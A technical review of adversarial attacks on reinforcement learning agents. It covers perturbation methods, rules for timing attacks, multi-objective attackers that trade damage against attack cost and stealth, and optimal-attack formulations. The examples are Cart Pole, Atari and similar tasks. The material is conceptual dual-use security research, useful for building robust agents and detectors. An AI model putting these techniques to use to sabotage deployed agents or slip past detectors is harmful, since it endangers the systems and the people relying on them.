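# Training adversarial attackers with multi-objective reinforcement learning

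## Background: attackers, victims and learning with two objectives

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to make sequences of decisions that earn a high total reward. Such agents play video games, steer simulated robots and trade in financial markets. Like other systems built on neural networks, a trained agent can fail when an attacker slightly alters what it observes or the actions it sends out. The attacker can also be a reinforcement learning agent, which learns which changes do harm, and when, by repeatedly attacking the same victim instead of following a hand-written rule.

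Such an attacker usually has two conflicting aims. It tries to do as much damage as possible, and to do so with little effort or without being noticed. In 2020 García, Majadas and Fernández proposed training an attacker for both aims at once with multi-objective reinforcement learning, a set of methods for agents with more than one quantity to maximise. Most of the evidence about such attacks comes from games, simulated control tasks and image classifiers.

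### The victim's task

Researchers describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function T(s, a, s′) that gives the probability of moving from state s to state s′ after action a, and a reward function that assigns a number to each step. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy, written π, is the agent's rule for choosing: it maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. The return is the sum of rewards over an episode,

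r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …,

where the discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

One example is the Farama Foundation's *Cart Pole*, a standard exercise for learning algorithms, in which a pole stands on a cart that runs along a frictionless track. The state has four numbers: the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity. The agent can push the cart left or right, and earns one point for every step. The episode ends when the pole tilts more than 12 degrees, when the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, or after 500 steps. A good policy therefore earns 500 points per episode without discounting, or about 99 with γ = 0.99.

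The Q-value Q(s, a) also matters for attacks. It is the return the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. With the pole upright and the cart in the middle, pushing left and pushing right have nearly equal Q-values, because the policy can correct either push a moment later. With the pole at 11 degrees and falling to the right, the two Q-values differ widely, because pushing right may keep the episode going, while pushing left ends it.

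### Where the attacker stands

The victim receives observations from the environment and sends actions back. An attacker can alter either. It attacks an observation by replacing the true reading x with an altered reading x′. For example, when the pole leans one degree left, the victim receives "one degree right" and pushes the wrong way. When the attacker alters an action instead, the victim reads the angle correctly and chooses "right", but the motor receives "left".

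A false observation doesn't alter the cart or pole directly, so it affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the victim's decision, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. They class a false action as a change to the environment's dynamics, because it reaches the environment whatever the victim intended. Their survey also covers attackers who interfere with the environment itself, for example by shoving the cart. That requires control over the physical system or the simulator, whereas altering an observation or an action only means changing a few numbers in transit. Most published attacks alter what the victim observes, and Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found relatively few that target actions. Attacks that falsify rewards are a separate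 subject because they corrupt an agent's training, and a trained agent no longer uses its reward function.

### Adversarial examples

Attacks on observations descend from work on image classifiers. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered very slightly so that a model gets it wrong, although a person would hardly see the difference. For a model f and an original input x, the attacker looks for the nearest input that changes the output:

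minimise ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x) ≠ f(x′).

Solving this exactly is slow. A popular shortcut, the fast gradient sign method, turns the problem round: it fixes the size of the change at ε and looks for the most harmful change of that size. The perturbation is

η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where θ stands for the model's parameters, y for the correct answer and J for the loss, a measure of how wrong the model is. In words, the method works out for each pixel whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss, and then moves every pixel by ε in the worse direction. Tiny changes suffice because they add up. If the model were linear, its output would move by ε times the sum of the absolute sizes of all its coefficients, and an agent that plays Atari games from four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels has 28,224 inputs.

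Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, applied the method to agents. A policy has no correct label, so they assumed the victim plays well, treated its preferred action as the label, and changed the input to make that action less likely. They tested four Atari games and three training algorithms (DQN, TRPO and A3C). In many cases a perturbation of ε = 0.001, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the victim's score by half or more. A change this small is invisible, but it is also lost when a computer stores the picture in the usual 8-bit format, so the attacker must be able to alter the victim's input after that conversion.

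They also let the attacker concentrate the same total amount of change in a few pixels, and this did the most harm. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the perturbation added a fake ball below the real one. Changing every pixel a little and changing a few pixels a lot are both "small" attacks, but under different definitions of small. The choice of definition matters once perturbations are penalized for their size.

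An attack on a classifier succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) argued in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* that an attack on an agent succeeds to the extent that the agent loses reward, and that a wrong action may not reduce its reward at all. In Pong, for example, it hardly matters which way the paddle moves when the ball is at the far side of the screen. The harm from a bad move can also appear many steps later, because every action changes what the victim sees next. The attacker therefore has to choose when to attack as well as which perturbations to use. In an episode of L steps there are 2ᴸ possible choices of timing alone, which is a 151-digit number for a full episode of Cart Pole.

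### Three rules for when to attack

The earliest attacks used simple rules to decide when to perturb the victim's observations. Huang and colleagues used the simplest rule, perturbing the observation at every step, which later authors call the uniform attack. *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark library for such attacks, credits Huang and colleagues with the first systematic demonstration that policies are vulnerable to these perturbations.

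Kos and Song (2017), in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*, wanted to touch fewer frames. Their value-threshold attack strikes only when the victim expects a high return, on the reasoning that it must then be close to scoring. Villanueva, Villacañas and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks on Policies Through Density Estimation*, write the trigger in terms of Q-values, with a threshold β that the attacker sets by hand:

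attack at step t if maxₐ Q(sₜ, a) > β.

The original version used a closely related quantity, the victim's estimate of the expected return from a state, with a threshold of 1.4. Kos and Song tested it only on Pong. About 120 perturbations per episode timed this way did far more harm than about 125 injected at every tenth frame. They also found that computing a new perturbation every tenth frame and reusing it in between worked as well as computing a new one for every frame. This reduces computation but still perturbs every frame, so its usefulness depends on which of the two the attacker needs to limit.

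The reasoning behind the value-threshold trigger suits Pong better than other tasks. In Cart Pole, the reward is one point per step, so the expected return is highest when the pole is upright and the cart is central. An attacker using this trigger would therefore attack when the victim is safest and can most easily recover.

The strategically-timed attack of Lin and colleagues avoids that trap by looking at how much the choice of action matters. It compares the probabilities that the victim gives to its most and least preferred actions:

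attack at step t if maxₐ π(sₜ, a) − minₐ π(sₜ, a) ≥ β.

Some victims, such as those trained with DQN, produce Q-values instead of probabilities. For these, Lin and colleagues first convert the Q-values into probabilities with the softmax function, which gives larger values exponentially larger shares. Villanueva and colleagues drop the conversion and use the raw gap:

attack at step t if maxₐ Q(sₜ, a) − minₐ Q(sₜ, a) > β.

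With only two actions, as in Cart Pole, the versions for Q-values attack at the same moments once the attacker rescales β, but with more actions they can attack at different moments. Once the trigger condition is met, the attacker searches for a perturbation that makes the victim take its least preferred action, rather than just any different action.

On five Atari games, this attack lowered the victims' scores as much as the uniform attack did while perturbing observations at a quarter of the steps on average. Lin and colleagues said this made the attack stealthier, since an attacker who perturbs every observation is more likely to be caught. That sounds plausible, but they measured reward against the share of steps attacked and did not test whether a detector would catch either attack.

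Using the victim's Q-values to time attacks has a subtler problem. A Q-value is the expected return if the victim takes a given action and then carries on undisturbed, so it doesn't account for further attacks. Two wrong pushes in a row may topple a pole that would have stayed up after either push alone. A trigger that examines one step at a time misses this combined effect, which an attacker can learn from the outcomes of whole episodes.

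### Damage and cost as two objectives

Lin and colleagues started with a more ambitious formulation, in which the attacker chooses all the attack times and perturbations together to minimise the victim's return while attacking at no more than Γ steps. They judged this problem too hard to solve directly and used the threshold instead. The original formulation still has the two ingredients of a multi-objective problem, since the attacker must lower the victim's return and limit the number of attacks.

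A multi-objective Markov decision process is like an ordinary one, except that each step yields a vector of rewards with one number per objective, so a policy's value is also a vector. As long as the victim's policy stays fixed, the attacker can treat the victim as part of the environment and has its own decision process. Its two rewards are the harm it does and the negative of the effort it spends.

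Vectors do not line up from worst to best as single numbers do. One policy Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and strictly better on at least one. The Pareto front consists of the policies that no other policy dominates. Suppose an attacker of Cart Pole had only five attack policies to choose from and paid 10 points per perturbation. The figures here are invented:

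| Attack policy | Perturbations per episode | Attack cost | Damage (points the victim loses) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 50 | 200 |
| C | 20 | 200 | 260 |
| D | 30 | 300 | 450 |
| E | 30 | 300 | 240 |

C dominates E, since it does more damage with fewer perturbations. A, B, C and D form the Pareto front. Which of them is best depends on how the attacker weighs damage against the number of perturbations, and there are three common ways to handle this trade-off.

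The attacker can cap one objective and maximise the other. With a cap of 20 perturbations per episode, the best choice is C.

It can also add the objectives together with a weight w between 0 and 1 and maximise the single number

w · damage − (1 − w) · cost.

Below w = 0.2 the best policy is A, which never attacks. Between 0.2 and 0.5 it is B, and above 0.5 it is D. A weighted sum is practical because it is a single number, which any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise. But no weight selects C, although C is on the front. A weighted sum can reach only the outer rim of the front, known as its convex hull, and C lies below the straight line from B to D on a graph of damage against cost. The weight also means little unless the scale of the costs is known. If each perturbation cost 1 point instead of 10, the switching points would drop from 0.2 and 0.5 to about 0.02 and 0.09.

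The attacker can also compute the whole front and choose a trade-off later. Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) argue for this approach in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* when nobody knows the right trade-off in advance. They argue that engineers who tune a weighted sum by hand see only the few trade-offs they happen to try, and that doubling a weight does not double the corresponding outcome. A defender who wants to know what attackers could do also doesn't know the trade-off in advance, because the defender does not choose the attacker's weight.

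The simplest way to approximate a front is to train one policy for each of many weights. This takes a lot of computation, can produce the same policy several times, and still misses points such as C. Other algorithms keep a set of undominated value vectors for every state and action, but in 2021 Hayes and colleagues found that these mostly work only on problems small enough to fit in a table. Still others evolve a population of policies. *Particle Swarm Algorithm for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* ran a swarm of 20 small neural networks on simulated walking and swimming tasks and kept the undominated ones. This method beat four established evolutionary algorithms on some tasks but did poorly on others, such as controlling a humanoid body.

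Caps and weights are more closely related than the example suggests, because a Lagrange multiplier λ can turn a cap into a penalty per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the objective damage − λ · (cost − cap) ranks attack policies exactly as the weighted sum does with w = 1/(1 + λ). Paternain, Chamon and colleagues (2019) proved in *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* that, with the right λ, the maximum of this objective equals the most damage achievable under the cap, provided that rewards are bounded, some policy has a cost strictly below the cap, and policies may randomise. Under these conditions, caps and weights trace the same Pareto front, although there is no simple formula for the weight that matches a given cap.

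Randomising gets round the problem with C. An attacker who tosses a biased coin before each episode, and plays D with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, makes 20 perturbations on average and does 350 points of damage, well above C's 260. However, B and D score the same at the matching weight, w = 0.5, so a learning algorithm may well return B, which leaves most of the allowed perturbations unused, or D, which breaks the cap. *Deterministic Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Continuous-Space Constrained MDPs* (2024) makes the general point that the policies that are optimal at the right weight and the policies that solve the capped problem are different sets. The mixture also respects the cap only on average. In six episodes out of ten the attacker makes 30 perturbations, so staying under the cap on average offers little protection if somebody is watching one of those episodes.

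The perturbation limit ε that many attacks use is another kind of cap. It bounds the size of each change but not the number of changes. A cap on size or number does not directly limit how conspicuous an attack is, and some later attackers work instead under a limit on statistical detectability, the evidence that an observer can gather from the data.

### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker has access to the victim's internal parameters. The fast gradient sign method requires this access because it computes a gradient through the victim's network, and the two threshold rules require the victim's values or action probabilities. In a black-box attack, the attacker has no such access. Usage varies in borderline cases. Villanueva and colleagues call the uniform attack black-box, which is fair for its timing, since attacking at every step requires no knowledge of the victim,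 but computing the perturbations with the fast gradient sign method still requires the victim's parameters.

An attacker that cannot see the victim's parameters can train a substitute. Huang and colleagues considered attackers in this position who could still use the victim's training environment. Such an attacker trains its own agent on the same task, computes perturbations against that agent and applies them to the real victim. In the easier variant, the attacker knows which algorithm trained the victim but not the random starting point of the training. In the harder variant, it does not know the algorithm either. An attacker can also learn by reinforcement learning, trying perturbations and observing how much reward the victim loses. This does not require computing a gradient through the victim's network, but it does require many episodes with the victim or a good copy.

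Both routes raise the question of transfer, which is whether an attack still succeeds on inputs, victims or tasks other than those it was trained on. Huang and colleagues found that their perturbations transferred to other agents playing the same game, but were less effective. They computed those perturbations separately for each frame, whereas a learned attack policy also has to transfer its timing, which it learned from one particular victim's mistakes and recoveries.

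## The 2020 proposal: an attacker that trades damage against attack cost

An attacker that learns from whole episodes needs a measure of success that covers whole episodes. García, Majadas and Fernández (2020) supplied one in *Learning adversarial attack policies through multi-objective reinforcement learning* by treating the entire attack as a single learning problem. Like Lin and colleagues before them, they objected that any wrong output counts as a success in attacks adapted from image classifiers. Their main complaint was that such attacks are "blind for long-term goals". They argued that an attacker should consider the later consequences of each perturbation and learn with two objectives: to maximise the victim's loss of performance and to minimise the cost of the attacks.

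In Cart Pole, if the victim can recover from one wrong push but not from two in a row, the first push does no damage by itself, so an attacker that judges each perturbation by its immediate effect never causes that push.

The complaint still appears in *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* (He, Yu and colleagues, 2026), which raises it against attacks that compute a new gradient at every time step and describes attackers trained by reinforcement learning as the response.

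### A forerunner with a single reward

García had earlier supervised a bachelor's thesis on a simpler attacker of this kind, *Aplicación de Aprendizaje por Refuerzo Adversario en Juegos de Atari* (López Baeza-Rojano, 2019). López Baeza-Rojano attacked neural networks that had learned to play the Atari games Pong and Breakout. The main perturbation was a Gaussian filter that blurred the image so slightly that a person would hardly notice.

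The first attacker in the thesis followed a hand-written rule that blurred the picture only when the ball was near the paddle and approaching it. In Breakout, this took about 120 perturbations per episode, compared with 1,520 when the attacker blurred every frame, and it lowered the victim's score by about as much or more. Timing clearly mattered, but it had been worked out by a person who understood the game.

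López Baeza-Rojano then let an attacker learn it. The thesis reduced each picture to the ball's cell on a coarse grid (54 possibilities), the paddle's cell (9) and whether the ball was approaching or moving away (2), which makes 972 states. In each state the attacker could blur the picture or leave it alone. It learned with Q-learning, an algorithm that keeps a table of estimated Q-values and corrects them after every step. The reward was

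- 10 if the attacker blurred the picture and the victim changed its action,
- −1 if the attacker blurred the picture and the victim did not change its action,
- 0 if the attacker did nothing.

The −1 is a rudimentary attack cost, but it applies only to perturbations that fail. On a single step, blurring is worthwhile whenever it has more than a 1 in 11 chance of changing the victim's action. A more serious flaw is that the 10 points reward any changed action, harmful or not, which is the standard of success used for attacks on classifiers. Because every further frame is another chance to earn 10 points, the attacker could even learn to prolong the game, fooling the victim as often as possible without making it lose.

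### The attacker's states, actions and rewards

The 2020 formulation fixes this by measuring damage in the victim's own performance and penalizing attacks separately. It requires the victim's policy π to stay fixed. The victim's action then depends only on what it receives, and the next state depends only on the true state and that action, so the attacker needs only the true state s to decide.

At each step the attacker reads s and chooses a perturbation δ, where δ = 0 means doing nothing. The victim receives s + δ and takes the action π(s + δ). The environment then moves to a new state s′ with probability

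T(s, π(s + δ), s′).

This expression includes both the true state s and the false one, because the cart and the pole move according to where they really are.

The attacker's reward has one component for damage and another for cost. The simplest damage component is the negative of the victim's reward at that step. Its sum over an episode differs from the damage only by a constant, the return the victim would have earned undisturbed, so maximising one also maximises the other. The cost component is the negative of the cost of δ, which is zero when the attacker does nothing.

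Majadas, García and Fernández described a working version in more detail four years later, in *Clustering-based attack detection for adversarial reinforcement learning* (2024), where they used it to test a detector and called it the multi-objective attack. The attacker has six perturbations for each task, each of which adds noise to the numbers that describe the state. In a grid world of 10 by 10 cells, the noise shifts the victim's apparent position by up to one cell in each direction. In Cart Pole, it alters the readings of position, velocity, angle and angular velocity. Some perturbations are minor and others more damaging, and the larger ones have a higher attack cost, so the attacker learns both when to attack and how hard.

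### How the attacker learns

Majadas and colleagues set a weight w before training. At w = 0 the attacker considers only cost, and at w = 1 only damage. Once w is fixed, the two rewards collapse into one number, and an ordinary algorithm can do the rest. With Q-learning, for example, the attacker would update its estimate after every step by

Q(s, δ) ← Q(s, δ) + α [ w·d − (1 − w)·c + γ · max Q(s′, δ′) − Q(s, δ) ],

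where d is the damage reward, c is the cost of δ, α is the learning rate and the maximum runs over all the perturbations δ′ available in the next state. The part in square brackets is the gap between what the attacker has just experienced and what it expected.

The γ term lets the attacker plan ahead, because its Q-values, unlike the victim's, account for further attacks. In the example of the pole that falls after two wrong pushes, suppose that each perturbation has an attack cost of 1, the victim loses 10 points when the pole falls, and w = 0.5. Once the pole leans, the second perturbation is worth 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5. The first perturbation brings an immediate loss of 0.5 but makes the second possible. With γ = 0.99, the first is worth −0.5 + 0.99 × 4.5, or almost 4, so the attacker makes it.

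The weight w also affects when the attacker acts. Toppling a pole that already leans is worthwhile when w is above about 0.09, because the attacker is penalized for only one perturbation. Toppling an upright pole takes two perturbations and is worthwhile only when w is above about 0.17. An attacker with a weight between these values waits until something else has unbalanced the pole. This behavior follows from the attacker's rewards and doesn't have to be programmed.

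### Fronts for four tasks

García and colleagues used a multi-objective reinforcement learning algorithm to draw Pareto fronts for GridWorld, Cart Pole, Mountain Car and Breakout. In GridWorld, an agent walks from cell to cell towards a goal. In Mountain Car, a car whose engine is too weak to drive straight out of a valley has to rock back and forth to build up speed. Breakout is by far the largest of the four tasks if the victim sees the game as screen images.

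They found that the two objectives conflict in these tasks. Without a conflict, a single attack policy would be best on both objectives and the front would shrink to one point. The policy of never attacking is always at one end of the front because it has the lowest possible attack cost. At the other end is the policy that does the most damage, at the lowest attack cost that achieves it. The policies in between are the most informative. Two victims may lose the same amount when attack cost is unlimited, even though one loses half its score to a few low-cost perturbations and the other loses that much only at a much higher attack cost. The front shows this difference, which a test against one attack policy could easily miss.

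Majadas and colleagues tested their detector with only two weights, 0.7 for an attacker that prioritizes damage and 0.2 for one that prioritizes low attack cost. The detector caught both attackers in most cases. Two weights are reasonable for testing a detector, but they sample little of the Pareto front.

### What a weight can and cannot select

A small example with invented numbers shows how thin. An attacker has three policies:

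| Attack policy | Damage | Cost | Score: w × damage − (1 − w) × cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 7 | 3 | 10w − 3 |
| C | 10 | 5 | 15w − 5 |

None of the three dominates another. B scores higher than A when 10w − 3 > 0, or w > 0.3. C scores higher than B when 15w − 5 > 10w − 3, or w > 0.4. B therefore scores highest only when w is between 0.3 and 0.4. An analyst who tried only weights of 0.2 and 0.7 would get A and C, and would conclude that the attacker either does nothing or causes the most damage it can. Even trying every weight from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 would reach B only at 0.3, where it ties with A, and at 0.4, where it ties with C.

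Dividing the score by w shows why. The result is damage minus (1 − w)/w times cost, so an attacker accepts another unit of cost only if it adds more than (1 − w)/w points of damage. Moving from A to B adds 7 points of damage for 3 units of cost, or 2.33 per unit. Moving from B to C adds 3 points for 2 units, or 1.5 per unit. An attacker therefore stops at B if (1 − w)/w is between 1.5 and 2.33.

If B's damage falls from 7 to 4, B is still undominated, because it does more damage than A and costs less than C, but its score becomes 7w − 3. It now beats A only if w is above 3/7, about 0.43, and beats C only if w is below 0.25, so no weight makes B the best choice. The step from A to B adds only 1.33 points of damage per unit of cost, while the step from B to C adds 3, so any weight that favors the first step also favors the second. Such increasing returns are likely wherever a victim can recover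 from a few scattered perturbations but not from several in quick succession.

If only averages matter, the attacker loses nothing by missing this weaker B. It can choose at random before each episode, playing C with probability 0.6 and A with probability 0.4. Its average damage is then 6 and its average cost 3, which is 2 more damage than B for the same cost. Playing C with probability 0.4 instead would match B's damage of 4 at a cost of 2.

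### When averages are the wrong measure

Averages suit an attacker that runs thousands of episodes and gets a single bill for them all, for example for computing time. They are misleading when something happens in one episode that later episodes cannot make up for.

Suppose an operator's alarm stops the attack and undoes its damage as soon as the cost of an episode exceeds 4. Policy C then achieves nothing, because it always sets off the alarm. Mixing A and C also achieves nothing, since A does no damage. The weaker B achieves 4 points every time. Yet the mixture's average outcome without the alarm, 6 points of damage at a cost of 3, looks both safe and better than B. This average is misleading because the alarm's limit applies to the cost of each episode.

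Researchers call the result the scalarised expected return when they take the average first and then apply the rule, and the expected scalarised return when they apply the rule to every episode and then average. The two are equal for a weighted sum but can differ greatly for a nonlinear rule such as the alarm's.

In 2025 Peng, Tian and Fain studied agents that maximise the expected scalarised return. The value of a further reward then depends on how much the agent has already accumulated, so the best policy depends on more than the current state. Their method therefore tracks the time and the rewards collected so far. An attacker facing the alarm would need to do the same. It should act differently when it has used 3.5 of its 4 units than when it has used none, even if the pole is at the same angle. A policy whose only inputs are the states of the cart and the pole cannot distinguish these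 two cases.

The algorithm of Peng and colleagues finds approximately optimal policies when the rule is smooth, meaning that a small change in the outcome changes its value only slightly. An alarm that trips at exactly 4 makes the value jump, so an attacker would first have to replace the jump with a gradual penalty.

### Limits of the method

The meaning of a weight depends on the units of damage and cost, which differ between tasks. With the settings of Majadas and colleagues, a Cart Pole episode lasts at most 300 steps and a grid-world episode at most 30. There is also no natural way to convert a perturbation measured in grid cells into one measured in metres per second. A weight of 0.7 therefore doesn't represent the same attitude to risk in different tasks unless their rewards and costs are first put on a common scale.

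Majadas and colleagues also chose the perturbations by hand. They avoided very strong noise, which their detector would easily catch, and very weak noise, which might not disturb the victim at all. They therefore balanced damage against cost to some extent before the attacker started to learn. Any front computed this way shows the best an attacker can do with those six perturbations. A seventh could do more damage at the same cost, so a defender should read the front as a minimum estimate of the threat.

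The noise isn't always small, either. In Mountain Car, it changes the position and velocity readings by up to 0.025 each. That is a little over 1% of the range for position, which runs from −1.2 to 0.6, but 18% of the range for velocity, which runs from −0.07 to 0.07. In Cart Pole, the noise on the angle goes from −0.43 to 0.25. If those figures are in radians, the unit the standard software uses for the angle, the largest error is about 25 degrees, in a task that ends when the pole tilts by 12 degrees. A cost that rises with the size of the noise discourages large perturbations but still allows them, whereas a fixed limit excludes anything above the cap.

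The hand-picked set also complicates comparisons with other attacks. In the 2024 experiments, the uniform, strategically-timed and value-threshold attackers drew at random from the same six perturbations and ignored their cost. Only the multi-objective attacker learned which perturbation to use. Any advantage it has over the others therefore combines better timing with a better choice of noise, and the experiments don't show how much each contributes. They also give little evidence of how it would compare with the original strategically-timed attack, which computes a perturbation that pushes the victim towards its least preferred action.

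Another limit is that the victim in the 2024 version finishes training before the attack begins and keeps the same policy throughout. If the victim kept learning, the attacker's environment would change, and perturbations that once worked might fail. The front would change too, so the one García and colleagues drew describes only one trained victim at one moment.

The tasks are also small. The grid world has 100 positions, and the state consists of two numbers in Mountain Car and four in Cart Pole. The victims that Majadas and colleagues trained for the two control tasks are networks with two hidden layers of 24 to 48 units, a design based on the 2020 work. An attacker can explore such tasks thoroughly with little compute, and can repeat the training for many weightings of damage against attack cost. These results are weak evidence about a victim that has a large network and camera input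 and performs a long task, where even one training run may take a lot of compute.

### Putting effort into the discount factor

The trouble with weights has led some researchers to look for another way to account for attack cost. In *Should Importance of an Attack's Future be Determined by its Current Success?*, Bector, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied a different kind of attack, in which the attacker alters the environment while the victim is still learning, to teach it a behaviour the attacker has chosen. This attacker also has two aims: to instil the behaviour accurately and to change the environment as little as possible.

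Bector and colleagues reject a weighted sum of the two because some differences between the actual and the intended situation cancel out, and separate terms would still penalize them. They also reject a single combined distance that earlier attackers used, because it poorly distinguishes a very accurate attack with moderate effort from a moderately accurate attack with little effort.

In the γDDPG algorithm, the reward measures only accuracy. The discount factor γ accounts for effort by rising as the attacker moves the environment further from its original form. At the start, the attacker has changed little, so γ is small and the attacker is short-sighted, looking for a good result close to the original environment. If it finds none, its changes accumulate, γ grows, and later rewards carry more weight. If it then returns to a lightly altered environment with better accuracy, γ falls and the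 search narrows again.

This makes accuracy the first priority and effort the second, without requiring the designer to set an exchange rate between them. The designer still has to choose the smallest and largest values of γ and how it depends on effort. The approach also doesn't produce a Pareto front, so it suits an attacker that already knows which aim comes first, but is less informative for a defender who wants to see the whole range of possible attackers. Bector and colleagues tested it in a three-dimensional grid world, so it too has been shown only on a small task.

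### A timing network with one fixed mixture

*Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), by contrast, uses a single mixture of rewards from the outset. Its attacker chooses only between "None" and "Attack", which adds a perturbation to the image before it reaches the victim. The stated goal is to reduce the victim's performance in the fewest attack steps. The argument for learning when to attack is the familiar one that threshold rules ignore long-term reward.

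The 2020 proposal combines two types of reward to balance effectiveness against stealth, and the attacker learns when to attack from the combined reward. The attack is white-box, so it needs access to the victim's network.

This decision is narrower than the one in the 2020 method. The timing network does not choose the perturbation's strength, whereas the attacker in the 2024 experiments could choose a weaker perturbation to reduce the attack cost. The fixed mixture is also limiting, because each mixture produces only one attack policy, with a single compromise between effectiveness and stealth. Getting a stealthier attacker requires choosing another mixture and training again, and a small change in the mixture can change the behaviour a great deal. In the example with the weaker B, the attacker switches directly from A to C as the weight passes one third.

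Counting attack steps is also only one way to define stealth. *State-Aware Perturbation Optimization for Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes STAR, an attack that uses a soft mask to suppress redundant perturbations, on the reasoning that this makes it both stealthier and more effective. Another part of its objective steers the victim into a wide spread of vulnerable states. STAR limits its perturbations through the way it builds them, so its user has no penalty on attacking to vary and gets no curve of damage against attack cost.

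### Multi-objective attackers in 2025 and 2026

More recent work uses explicitly multi-objective methods, but mostly for other pairs of objectives. *MOS-Attack* (2025), for instance, uses the terminology of Pareto fronts for ordinary adversarial examples. An attack on a classifier usually maximises one surrogate loss, a smooth stand-in for the yes-or-no question of whether the model is wrong. Different surrogates succeed on different inputs, so *MOS-Attack* optimises several together and searches for a set of solutions. All its objectives measure damage rather than attack cost, and it produces perturbations for single inputs, without a policy that decides when to use them.

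Systems that test self-driving cars are closer to the 2020 proposal. Their "attacker" is a test generator, and the victim is the driving software. *Reinforcement Learning for Testing Interdependent Requirements in Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) trains a generator to set up road situations in which the car violates several requirements at once. After each new set-up, the car drives for a while, and the generator receives a vector with one reward per requirement.

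The learning algorithm, Envelope Q-learning, avoids a separate training run for each weight. It samples new weights during training and stores reward vectors without tying them to particular weights, so the generator can learn from the same drive several times under different priorities. Applied to damage and attack cost, this would let one attacker learn a range of trade-offs from shared experience, which matters most when episodes with the victim are expensive. The testing system instead uses it for objectives that are different kinds of failure. Provoking one failure may well help provoke another, whereas attack cost always counts against the attacker.

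*ScenePilot* (2026) is the closest in form. It sets up a multi-objective Markov decision process in which the learned policy controls every road user except the car under test. At each step, the policy receives one reward for the risk to that car and another for physical feasibility. The tested car's driving policy is fixed, and *ScenePilot* treats it as part of the environment, just as an attacker can treat a fixed victim.

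The second signal serves a different purpose from attack cost. A generator rewarded only for risk could learn to produce crashes that no driver could avoid, such as a vehicle appearing directly in front of the car, and such crashes can't be used to judge the driving software. *ScenePilot* therefore concentrates on a narrow range of situations that are physically possible but beyond the car's ability. Minimising attack cost does not by itself keep an attacker within that range, because a single low-cost perturbation can show the victim something physically impossible, such as a pole that jumps from one side to the other between two readings.

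## Attackers trained for damage alone under a fixed perturbation limit

Most researchers who train attackers put no attack cost in the reward. They fix a perturbation limit ε, allow any change up to that size at every step, and train the attacker to do as much damage as it can. If h(s) is the false observation that the victim receives in state s, the attacker's problem is

minimise the victim's expected return, subject to ‖h(s) − s‖ ≤ ε in every state s.

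The bars denote a norm, or measure of size, and papers differ on which norm they use. The maximum norm is the largest change to any single input. The Euclidean norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so it grows with the number of inputs the attacker alters. Under either norm, the limit only determines which perturbations the attacker may choose, whereas the attacker in the 2020 proposal weighs damage against cost.

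### The best attack as a decision process

Russo and Proutiere (2019), in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies*, showed that finding the best attack on a fixed victim is itself a Markov decision process. This process has the same form as the one in the 2020 proposal, but without the attack cost. If the attacker picks a false state s̄ within ε of the true state s, and the victim then takes action a with probability π(a|s̄), the probability that the next state is s′ is

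T̄(s, s̄, s′) = Σₐ π(a|s̄) · T(s, a, s′).

The attacker's reward is again the negative of the victim's, averaged over the victim's possible actions:

r̄(s, s̄) = −Σₐ π(a|s̄) · r(s, a).

An attacker can solve this process exactly by dynamic programming if it knows the victim's policy and the environment, and can use reinforcement learning if it doesn't.

Russo and Proutiere compared the exact optimal attack with two short-sighted attacks in a 6-by-6 grid world. The victim lost a point per step until it reached one of two opposite corners, and the attacker could shift the victim's apparent position by one cell. The optimal attack kept the victim away from both corners forever from 27 of the 34 starting cells. An attack that only steers the victim away from its preferred action did so from 10 cells, and one that steers it towards the action with the lowest Q-value did so from 26. Planning ahead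 therefore gained very little over the better short-sighted attack.

The gap was wider on four control tasks, where the attacker learned with DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions. A fixed last layer of the attacker's network shrank any perturbation larger than ε. The table shows the average loss of return at ε = 0.05 for the victim that each attacker trained on. The gradient attack steers the victim towards the action with the lowest Q-value.

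| Task | Loss under the gradient attack | Loss under the learned attack |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car, discrete actions | 14.5% | 49.9% |
| Cart Pole | 6.3% | 16.5% |
| Mountain Car, continuous actions | 1.0% | 10.4% |
| Lunar Lander, continuous actions | none (0.4% gain) | 17.9% |

Russo and Proutiere also proved an upper bound on the damage. Suppose that moving the observation by a distance d changes the victim's action probabilities by at most L·d. Then no attack within the limit can lower the victim's expected return by more than

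2Lε/(1 − γ) · (R + γ·V),

where R is the largest reward per step and V the largest expected return. The bound explains why victims whose actions vary smoothly with the observation should be harder to attack, but it is very loose. In Cart Pole with γ = 0.99 it comes to about 20,000·Lε, while the victim has only about 99 points to lose. It therefore rules something out only if the attacker can shift the action probabilities by less than half a percentage point.

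McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, extended the construction to every channel an attacker might use. They split each step into four moments: the environment enters a state, the victim receives an observation, the victim's action reaches the environment, and the victim receives a reward. At each moment the attacker may replace the true value with another from an allowed set. The attacker makes four decisions per step, each discounted by γ^(1/4) so that a full step is discounted by γ.

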